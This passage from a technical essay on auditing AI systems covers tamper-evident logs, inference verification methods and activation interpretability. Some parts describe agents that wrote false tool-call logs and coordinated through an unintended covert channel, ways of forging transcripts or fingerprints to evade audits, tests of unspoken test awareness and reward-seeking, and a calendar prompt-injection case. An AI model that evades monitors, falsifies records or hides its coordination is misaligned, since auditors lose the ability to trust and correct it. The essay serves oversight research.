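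An auditor could use such statistics to detect a change that affects a whole service. If the operator added a steering vector to every request, for example, the average activation at that layer would shift by roughly that vector. Averages can't show what happened in one customer's run, unless the operator publishes them too often. If mₙ is the average over n vectors and mₙ₊₁ the average after one more, anyone with both can calculate the new vector exactly:

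h = (n + 1) × mₙ₊₁ − n × mₙ

The operator can prevent this by releasing averages only at long intervals and adding a little noise. Differential privacy is a standard way to choose the amount. If one activation value lies between −200 and 200, a limit that Dong and colleagues used, hiding a single user's value requires noise on the scale of 400/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, that noise would usually be larger than the value itself. In an average over a million users, one person can change the result by at most 0.0004, so noise on that scale is enough. Protecting thousands of values at once takes more noise, but averages over large groups can still be accurate. For single activations, Dong and colleagues had to raise ε to about 5,000 before the model worked nearly normally, and at that level their attack also worked.

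The remaining option is to keep fewer people's activations. An operator can save only flagged runs, which is easier to justify under data minimisation than saving everything, but the archive then consists largely of users' most sensitive conversations. The operator can also ask for consent, but people planning an attack will refuse, and a user who pastes in a colleague's email can't consent for the colleague. Consent works best after a complaint, when the customer wants an investigation and the operator can replay just the runs involved. Replaying them requires the stored tokens, so the customer has to complain before the operator deletes them, which could be within 30 days under OpenAI's default for developers.

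## How can a later auditor know that the record is true and complete?

A replay uses whatever tokens, seed and weight hash the record contains. If someone has altered them, the auditor gets activations from a run that never happened. The operator keeps the record and may itself be under investigation, so the auditor needs evidence beyond the operator's assurance that the record is true and complete.

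The auditor has to know that nobody has changed the record since the operator made it, that nothing is missing, and that the entries were true when written. Cryptography deals well with changes, less well with missing entries, and only partly with false ones.

### Linking entries with hashes

A hash, the short code used earlier to identify prompts and weights, is usually 32 bytes long however much data it covers, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each code also covers the code before it:

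cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If an operator edits entry 500 of 1,000, c₅₀₀ and every later code change. An auditor who noted c₁₀₀₀ before the edit will get a different value when they recompute the chain.

A hash chain is slow to check because the auditor needs data for every entry from the one being checked to the end of the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that with a chain, proving the presence of one random event in a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data. Their own log, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

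A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes pairs of those, until one code remains, called the root. Suppose an operator logs eight runs, and an auditor wants to check run 4. The operator sends the record of run 4 and three codes: the hash of run 3 (H₃), the combined hash of runs 1 and 2 (H₁₂), and the combined hash of runs 5 to 8 (H₅₋₈). The auditor hashes run 4 to get H₄ and calculates

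H₃₄ = H(H₃ ‖ H₄)

H₁₋₄ = H(H₁₂ ‖ H₃₄)

root = H(H₁₋₄ ‖ H₅₋₈)

If the result equals the root that the auditor already holds, run 4 is in the log unchanged. This is called an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds one code to the proof, so a log of a million runs needs 20 codes, or 640 bytes. The auditor sees nothing of the other 999,999 runs.

The auditor can use the same tree to check that a log has only grown. If the auditor saved the root when the log had four runs, that root was H₁₋₄. When the log has eight runs, the operator sends H₅₋₈, and the auditor checks that the two together give the new root. If the operator had changed run 2, the check would fail. For a million entries, such a consistency proof takes at most 21 codes.

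Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the system could log any kind of data. Their design puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of codes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

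Keeping a tamper-evident log takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines made the digital signatures. A service with a billion requests a day handles about 11,600 a second. Modern machines should easily manage that load if the operator logs one entry per run and signs once a minute.

The entry for a run can itself be a small tree, with separate branches for the tokens, the execution settings, the monitor scores and any saved activations. The operator can then prove to an auditor what a monitor's threshold was without showing what the user wrote.

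### Who holds the roots

All of this fails if only the operator has the old roots, because the operator can then edit an entry and rebuild the tree. In Certificate Transparency, the log's operator therefore signs each root together with the number of entries and the time, and gives out the result, called a signed tree head. The signature prevents the log's operator from later denying that it issued the tree head.

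An operator can still sign two different trees. It might show the customer concerned a tree that contains an embarrassing run, and show the regulator another tree that omits it. Both trees would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, say that users must for now treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave solutions out of their document.

If the operator showed the customer and the regulator different versions of the log, they would discover it by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach have clients pass every new root to auditors immediately, and the auditors exchange the roots they receive. This requires at least one honest auditor. The operator could also publish its roots somewhere that everyone sees the same copy.

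*Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes an early version of this idea, which linked the histories of several services whose operators didn't trust each other. AI developers could similarly record each other's roots in their own logs. A developer would then need help from its competitors to rewrite last month's entries. Each root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about users' conversations.

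Outside witnesses protect an entry only once they receive a root that covers it. If the operator sends them a root every hour, it has up to an hour to change an entry without anyone noticing.

An intruder on the logging machine could use the same gap. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker may take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in at 3 p.m. finds only the current key and can't work backwards to the one from 2 p.m., so they can't change earlier entries without being detected. They can still forge anything written afterwards. This matters for AI systems because the attacker might be the agent whose actions the machine records.

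### Deleting data without breaking the log

A log that allows no changes seems incompatible with a user's right to have data erased. The operator can avoid the conflict by keeping the conversation somewhere else and logging only a commitment to it, which Guo and colleagues write as

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

where m is the message and r, the salt, is a long random number. The commitment is binding, because the operator can't later find a different message that gives the same c. It is also hiding, because c tells nobody what m was. To erase the conversation, the operator deletes m and r. The commitment stays in the tree, so every root and every proof about other entries remains valid.

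The salt is necessary because people can guess short messages. Without it, anyone with the log could hash "My favourite colour is green." and a few thousand similar sentences and look for a match, even years after the deletion. The salt adds 32 random bytes that an attacker would also have to guess.

Destroying a conversation's encryption key, as described earlier, has the same effect. But *TrueErase*, a paper on securely deleting individual files, points out that this approach still needs a way to make sure the key is gone. If last night's backup includes the key, the conversation can still be decrypted. Backed-up salts pose a similar risk.

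After a deletion, an auditor can tell that an entry existed and where it stood in the log, but not what it contained. An operator could therefore erase an incriminating run and claim that a user had requested the deletion. Crosby and Wallach's design partly addresses this with a method called safe deletion, in which each entry has a label and each branch of the tree stores a summary of the labels below it. For example, if each label gives the date when the operator may delete the entry, a branch can store the latest date below it. The operator can then prove that a deleted branch contained only expired entries. An early deletion at a user's request would need its own log entry, with a commitment to the request.

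A hash can prove that a stored activation is the one the operator saved, but it doesn't work for comparing that activation with a replay, because the slightest numerical drift changes the hash completely. That comparison needs a method that tolerates small differences.

### Entries that never arrived

A Merkle tree can reveal that someone removed an entry, but only if the entry got into the tree. OpenAI (2026) described on its status page a failure to log entries in the first place. Those logs tracked administrative actions on customers' developer accounts, such as creating an API key or adding a user, not model runs.

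In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. It failed to set a variable that one of the new services needed to publish log events, so that service's events disappeared. A second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the errors, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from a customer on February 19, 2026, about three months later, and fixed it in a little over two hours.

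Recovering the missing events was harder. OpenAI asked Azure, its cloud provider, for detailed records of database changes, but none were available, so OpenAI rebuilt what it could from the current state of its databases. For all 18 types of event affected by the fault, it permanently lost the field that identified who had acted, including the user and IP address. For six of those types, it could recover only the latest change to each item. If someone had raised a customer's rate limit in December and restored it in January, the rebuilt log would show only the second change, without identifying who made it.

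Hashing would not have helped, because every event that reached the log would have passed verification. Sequence numbers might have helped if the service had also been required to report regularly. If each service numbers its events before sending them, and the log receives numbers 4,187 and 4,189, one is missing. Regular reports are needed because this service sent no events at all, which looks the same in the log as a service with nothing to record. Each service could, for example, send "last event: 4,189" every minute, even when nothing has happened. The log also needs a list of the services that should be reporting, and someone has to add each new service to it.

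OpenAI now also monitors each type of event separately for unexpected drops. Monitoring only the total could miss the loss of a rare type. Its main databases now also store the identity of the person who acted, as a second source.

Sequence numbers can reveal records lost by accident, but because the operator assigns them, a dishonest operator can leave a run out of the log and never give it a number. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by having the log give the submitter a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. The submitter can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't produce one, the timestamp is evidence against it. An AI provider could similarly return a signed receipt with every answer, containing a hash of the exchange. The customer could then prove that a run took place even if the provider left it out of the log.

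Nobody outside the company would get a receipt for an internal evaluation, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor therefore has to compare the log with records the operator produced for another purpose, such as the job scheduler's record of GPU time or the cloud computing bill. METR made this kind of comparison in its investigation when it took random messages from the agents' board and looked for their authors in the transcripts.

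Different parts of a log can also reveal gaps in each other. Ojewale and colleagues propose an architecture for this kind of record. The software that trains, tests and serves a model contains small pieces of code, called emitters, that send events to an append-only store. Auditors search the store through a separate interface. The record covers the model's whole life, from its training data to its monitoring in use. It includes approvals and waivers as separate entries, with the reasons for them.

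If a run's metadata contains a weight hash that no deployment event introduced, or a deployment has no approval before it, then either the operator broke its own procedure or an entry is missing, and the auditor knows where to look. But the store only records events that a component emits, so an engineer who changes a server by hand may leave no trace in it.

### Checking the tokens against the seed

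An operator can also perfectly preserve a record that was false when written. It might record the weight hash of the full model while running a compressed copy that is cheaper to serve. The operator may not know the record is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of companies that serve Kimi K2. Some of these companies' versions matched a reference version only 61–72% on rough statistics of how the model called tools.

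Their method Token-DiFR uses the seed check described earlier to test such claims. If v is the token that should have won according to the replayed logits z, the seeded noise g and the temperature T, and r is the token in the record, the score is

score = min( (z_v + T × g_v) − (z_r + T × g_r), cap )

It is zero for tokens that match, which make up at least 98% of tokens in honest runs. The cap keeps a single extreme value from dominating the average.

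With scores averaged over 300 tokens, Token-DiFR separated honest runs almost perfectly from runs with weights compressed to four bits. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. If the operator compresses only the KV cache, to eight bits, the auditor typically needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because the altered model still picks the same token as the original over 95% of the time. Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to checking a service across many answers than to checking a single short answer.

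A check that ignores the seed is easier to evade. One such check measures how probable the recorded tokens are on average under the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matched the expected value. The check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

The seed also makes it hard to invent a transcript. If the seed is already fixed, the chance that it would produce an invented text is the probability the model gives to the whole text. For 100 tokens with a typical probability of one half each, this is about 1 in 10³⁰. But the operator must not be able to choose the seed afterwards. If the answer is one word with a probability of 24%, trying about four seeds will usually find one that produces it. To prevent this, the customer can supply the seed, or the operator can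 commit to it before the prompt arrives.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers can run it themselves on open models, but only an auditor with privileged access can run it on closed ones. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, although they outline how it could work.

### Fingerprints of the activations

Activations give the auditor much more evidence per token than the output does, because they differ slightly even when the compressed model picks the right word. Activation-DiFR uses a random projection as its fingerprint: with a random table P, the operator reduces each activation a to P·a, perhaps eight numbers. The auditor replays the run, applies the same table to the new activation â, and measures the distance

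d = ‖P·a − P·â‖

Rounding differences give a smaller distance than a different computation does. The fingerprint, which doesn't require the sampling seed, detected four-bit weights from two tokens, or about four for a mixture-of-experts model with more natural variation.

*TOPLOC* (2025) presents an earlier fingerprint that stores the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's activation. It packs them into a polynomial that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 MB for a million-token run. Storing one full layer of Kimi K2's activations for the same run would take 14.3 GB. The paper reports that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests and raised no false alarms.

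Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses smaller changes such as compressed weights. The weakness seems to be more in the threshold than in the fingerprint, because a separate classifier fitted to TOPLOC's data for each model detected four-bit weights from a few tokens. TOPLOC did need more storage than Activation-DiFR. In the hardest test, where the operator and the auditor used different GPUs, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect a compressed KV cache reliably, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

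TOPLOC has already been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used other people's untrusted computers to generate training text. Each contributor sent TOPLOC fingerprints with its work, and checking them was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The developers could check a random selection of batches and penalise bad results, since contributors didn't know which batches would be checked.

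A fingerprint can show that the text and the activations belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. Suppose an agent threatens someone, and an employee replaces the threat in the transcript with a polite refusal. The employee then runs the edited transcript through the correct model as prefill and stores the new fingerprints. An auditor's replay will match them, because the model does compute those activations when it reads that text. The developers of INTELLECT-2 had separate checks for sampling, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using their two methods together.

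They also argue that faking a fingerprint is pointless for a company trying to save money, because it would have to run the full model anyway. That may be slightly too strong, since prefill is several times faster than generation. The argument doesn't apply to an operator that wants to hide an incident, for which a second pass through the model would be a trivial expense. The best protection against the employee is to have an outside witness receive a root covering the original transcript before anyone knows about the threat, because the edited version then won't match the log.

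Fingerprints may also reveal what a user wrote. A fingerprint of eight 16-bit numbers holds 128 bits, far more than the roughly 17 needed to identify a token, so the attack on random projections described earlier would probably work on fingerprints too. An operator should log a salted commitment to the fingerprints and store the fingerprints as securely as the text.

### Checks that keep the weights secret

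IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, is for auditors who can't access the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to its full-precision model. During each run, the provider records the information behind every choice of token or expert, about 1 KB per token, and sends the customer a commitment to this data with the answer. It can delete the data after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

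The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and announces the audit only after receiving the answer. The provider must then repeat the computation in 32-bit arithmetic, following the choices it recorded, and prove how far the original probabilities were from the recomputed ones. The proof reveals these distances but not the weights.

For Llama 3 70B, the total variation distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the provider honestly used 16-bit arithmetic, 1.7% when it secretly used 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. With a threshold set for an estimated one false alarm per 100,000 requests, IMMACULATE detected 42–99% of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3–10.3% of those computed in 8 bits. Because it misses most 8-bit requests, it relies on about 3,000 random audits.

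The recording slowed the server by 1% or less. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answers, but they add little time overall if the auditor checks fewer than one request in 100,000. In these tests the repeated computation ran in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that its owner can't secretly interfere with, so the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests in order to save money. IMMACULATE can show that a service is generally honest, but it would probably miss a provider that falsified one record in a million.

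Running the model itself in an enclave would cover every request. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100, but only certain GPUs support enclaves, and large operators would have to redesign much of their infrastructure.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify mathematically that a computation followed the committed weights, without seeing the weights or trusting any hardware. These proofs are slow to produce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited one system that needed 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. For another system and a 13-billion-parameter model, they cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments.

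That rules out proving everything, but a dispute may depend on a very short answer. At 44 minutes a token for a 7-billion-parameter model, a proof for 20 tokens would take about 15 hours. Leading models are far larger, and Guo and colleagues add that existing systems of this kind work only with whole-number arithmetic. The proof would therefore cover a whole-number version of the model, whose activations would differ somewhat from those of the model that answered the customer.

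| Method | Data kept per token | Reported detection | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Nothing beyond the tokens and the seed | 4-bit weights, within 300 tokens | The weights and the seed |
| Activation-DiFR | From under 1 byte to about 30 | 4-bit weights, from 2–4 tokens | The weights |
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes | Changed model, prompt or precision | The weights |
| IMMACULATE | About 1 KB | 8-bit arithmetic, in 1.3–10.3% of requests | A proof from the operator |
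| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing until someone requests a proof | Any departure from the committed computation | A proof, at 44 minutes a token for a small model |

### Joining the pieces for groups of agents

When several agents work together, an auditor also has to find out which of them caused the harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signatures, Merkle trees and replay to find this out in groups of robots directed by language models.

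In Audita, every message between agents contains its author, its content, the hashes of the earlier messages it responds to, its intended effect, and the author's signature. At regular intervals, a recorder puts the latest messages into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. To investigate an accident, Audita discards any message that fails verification and follows the hashes back from the harmful event to earlier messages. It then reruns the events without a suspected message to see whether the accident still happens.

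Audita assigns degrees of responsibility. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, each gets half the responsibility. Audita also separates causing harm from breaking a rule, so an agent that passes on a bad order in good faith counts as involved but not culpable.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models that solved maths problems, some with deliberately planted errors. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the responsibility it assigned and the true values. Audita's error was 0.159–0.170, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the logs and named a culprit. Shapley values, an established way of dividing credit among contributors, came fairly close to Audita at 0.223.

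The tampering tests are more relevant to an auditor. Forged messages had no effect on Audita's result. When the same forgeries were added to an unsigned copy of the record, the error rose to 0.365, and an innocent agent got the blame in all 450 trials. Audita can't prevent deletions, but it detected every one and identified the author of the missing message. It then gave a range for each agent's responsibility that always included the true value.

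These results assume exact replay, no influence outside the recorded channel, and no stolen keys. To get exact replays, Du and Chen ran requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server, which would be impractical for any commercial service's original runs. Replays on ordinary hosted models give only statistical evidence.

The most doubtful assumption is that agents communicate only through the recorded channel. In a test that moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but made no false attributions. The agents in the July 2026 incident communicated through a store of software packages that nobody had intended as a channel, so a recorder on the official channel would have missed most of their communication.

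Audita's exact calculation also takes twice as long with each additional suspect. It can handle about eight suspects in a second, which suggests about 20 in an hour, but about 700 agents joined the July attack. All the evidence so far comes from simulations. On 184 logs that nobody could rerun, taken from an existing benchmark, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models reading the same logs.

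### False before anyone logged it

Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can put garbage into their log, which guarantees only that the garbage stays there unchanged. If Anthropic's rigged calculator, which returned 492 when the answer was 491, had written to a log like this, an inclusion proof would establish that the tool returned 492. An auditor could use that proof to learn what the model read, but not to find the correct answer.

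Agents can create false entries too, as some did in July 2026, when the recorded tool calls didn't match what had run. An operator can make this harder by recording commands and results from outside the agent's container, on a system the agent can't reach. If the log shows requests to a website or outside service, the auditor can ask its owner for a second record. If a request appears in the agent's log but not in the owner's, one of the two records is wrong.

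More simply, a dishonest operator can run the model, discard an answer it dislikes before logging anything, and run the model again with a new seed. The log then contains a real run with the correct weights, the seed that run actually used and valid fingerprints, so every check in this section will pass. If the operator never sent the first answer to a customer, no customer has a receipt for it. The auditor would have to find it through the extra GPU time, a seed that the operator committed to but that has no logged run, or an employee willing to talk.

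## How far does an activation support a claim about what the model was doing?

Suppose the record is sound, and an auditor has a vector that the model really computed, such as the one at the token where Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 although the rigged tool had returned 492. From that vector, the auditor might draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The vector occurred: the model computed these numbers at this layer for this token.
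2. The vector carried information about the conflict between the two answers.
3. The model used that information in a later step of its computation.
4. The model acted because of it, and would have answered differently without it.

### The evidence each claim needs

To establish that the vector occurred, the auditor needs only an authentic record or a good replay. No interpretability tool is necessary.

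To show that the vector carried information about some fact X, the auditor needs a decoder, such as a probe, that works on cases where the answer is known. This claim is weak on its own because different prompts almost never produce the same vector, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle recover any fact about the prompt, including facts the model ignored. The claim is stronger if a simple decoder can recover X, even after the auditor controls for things that usually accompany X.

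Even then, X may not have affected the model's behaviour. In a simplified example, an activation is a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 if the model represents the conversation as a test, and the second is 1 if it represents the request as dangerous. Model A refuses dangerous requests, and model B refuses whenever it represents the conversation as a test.

| | Saved vector | What the model did | What it does if the first number is set to 0 |
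|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 1) | Refused | Refuses |
| Model B | (1, 1) | Refused | Complies |

The saved vector and the refusal are the same for both models. The models differ only in the last column, which the auditor has to fill in by changing the vector and running the remaining layers, and this requires the weights. Saved vectors from later layers would show what the model computed from (1, 1), but not what it would have computed from (0, 1). With many saved runs, the auditor could compare refusals in tests with refusals elsewhere, but tests differ from ordinary requests in other ways too.

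*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example of testing an explanation by changing a model's activations. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the model had not been using its representation of Texas to reach the answer, the replacement would probably not have changed the answer in this way.

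Information can influence a model without determining its answer. For the rigged tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output. The model seems to have used the tool's result, but that result was not why it answered 491. A feature for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had worked out before calling the tool, outweighed the feature for "ends in 92".

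Claims about why a model acted are usually probabilistic. If a model refuses in 90% of samples, and in 20% after the auditor removes its representation of being tested, the representation clearly affects refusals, but the model might still have refused in the audited run without it. Repeating that run with its original seed and without the representation shows whether that answer changes. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have had a second reason to refuse that was sufficient on its own.

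### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Natural language autoencoders are a useful test of these distinctions because their descriptions often sound like claims about use or motive. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h and turns the snippets back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

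This objective doesn't reward readable English. In some early experiments, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. During the later training, they also penalise the verbaliser for moving far from that style. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

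FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Fine-tuning on summaries gives about 0.3–0.4, and the full training gives 0.6–0.8.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines Opus 4.6 for unspoken awareness of being tested by generating descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A transcript counted as aware if an automatic grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. In a test of destructive actions while coding, 16% of transcripts counted as aware, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary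 conversations on claude.ai.

These percentages depend on the counting rule. If descriptions wrongly referred to a test at one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions did count as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare sets of transcripts.

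The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. In the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own text did. This was partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a response of several thousand, but even descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion contained no sign of it. An auditor who finds no sign of awareness in these descriptions therefore learns little about whether the model took the scenario as real.

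Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The team instead changed conditions that should raise or lower such a belief:

- They compared tests with real use. Measured awareness was low in real use, even for traffic flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, which can resemble safety tests.
- They added or subtracted a steering vector for being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they sampled.
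- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a casual message from someone with lab results. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three changes. This objection seems weaker against the steering result, because the team derived the vector from two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. Researchers could separate the explanations by looking at real requests in benchmark format, such as an exam question pasted in by a student.

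The evidence supports the claim that the activations carried information about something that distinguishes tests from real use. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail the engineer because it suspected a test, since these experiments measured awareness and not the decision. To test that, an auditor could subtract the representation and count how often the model still refused.

The team came closer to supporting a causal claim in a simpler experiment. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Using the same method as for the rabbit rhyme, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and steered the model with the resulting vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

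Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that a belief about the reward comes before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the vector may act like adding a line to the prompt about even numbers being penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Many audits could leave that question open, because they are concerned with the effect on behaviour. A more practical problem is that the result depended on small details of the prompt and on how the computation was rounded, and the team apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

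### False statements in the descriptions

Descriptions often include false statements. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Some of these claims might still be true of the model's internal state. The descriptions were also informative, because another model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79–86% of questions about things like the text's topic and tense.

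Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their training runs. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld explain why reconstruction doesn't prevent such errors. Suppose a description contains two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the right vector. Replacing the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

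*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a related prediction on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to compare descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the activation's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a similar description with one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also treats the autoencoder's own description as true, which is doubtful given the error rates that Lek and colleagues found.

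*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines 1,517 claims by reversing each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. According to Sinha, it finds that reconstruction doesn't constrain most of the claims' content.

An auditor can check claims about the input against the transcript, but not claims about the model's reasoning, which Anthropic recommends confirming by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden goals, where researchers know the truth only if they planted the goal themselves. In one test with a planted goal, automated auditors with an autoencoder found it in 12–15% of attempts, while auditors with other tools found it in under 3%. The autoencoder's descriptions therefore seem useful for suggesting what to investigate, but much weaker as evidence on their own.

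### Exposure and commitment

A probe result is a simpler claim than a written description, but auditors can misread it too. In a typical case from Sinha's study of tool-using agents, a user asks when their next yoga class is, and a calendar entry contains an attacker's instruction to send an email first. Sinha distinguishes exposure, where the agent's input contains malicious content, from commitment, where the agent goes on to make the unsafe tool call.

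The main test used 280 cases with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 40 there was no attack, in 99 the agent resisted the attack, and in 141 it made the unsafe call. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. The probe raised an alarm before the unsafe call in all 141, but it also raised one in all 99 cases where the agent resisted and in 18 of the 40 cases without an attack. Its alarms therefore could not be used to predict whether an attacked agent would make the unsafe call.

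Sinha then retrained the probes on attacked cases only, so that they could no longer rely on exposure. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the two text classifiers, the right-hand column gives results after training on attacked cases only.

| Method | Attacked or clean? | Will the agent obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on unsafe cases against all others | 1.000 | 0.672 |
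| Best probe trained on attacked cases only | Not applicable | 0.853 |
| Classifier that weighs words in the visible text | 0.790 | 0.855 |
| Classifier on the autoencoder's descriptions | 0.817 | 0.570 |
| Asking the model to predict its own action | 0.985 | 0.615 |

Pooling three descriptions of each activation raised the score from 0.570 to 0.704, so some of the loss came from random variation in the wording.

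An auditor can work out how much an alarm from the retrained probe is worth. With a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe cases, it also flags 34% of the cases where the agent resisted. Among attacked agents in this test, 59% obeyed. An alarm raises that to

(0.59 × 0.90) / (0.59 × 0.90 + 0.41 × 0.34) ≈ 79%

The probe's result is useful evidence but far from proof, and it applies only to attacks similar to those in its training data. On four attack templates that the probe had not seen in training, its score fell to 0.572, while a simpler probe scored 0.756.

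Even the retrained probe supports only the claim that the activations carried information about what the agent would do next. A classifier that saw only the text predicted this equally well, so the probe may be detecting features of the task that make obedience likely. Sinha did not alter the activations to see whether the agent's choice changed. Probes also detect different things in different models. A probe that Sinha trained to separate unsafe cases from all others in a Mistral model predicted obedience fairly well (0.835) but tended to score attacked cases lower than clean ones.

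### Can several mechanisms fit the same activations?

Interventions can support claims about use and cause, but they may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as

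(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Two formulas can give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, which makes them competing explanations of how a network works. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each part had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

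They also tried interventions. For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps, meaning that changing a step always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more valid explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

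One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method whose interventions may activate pathways that are normally dormant in the model. The method's defenders answered that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. This may be enough for an audit if every surviving explanation implies that the agent would have ignored the attacker without the calendar entry, but not if they differ on that point.

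Researchers could also set a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They could also test each explanation in several independent ways. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

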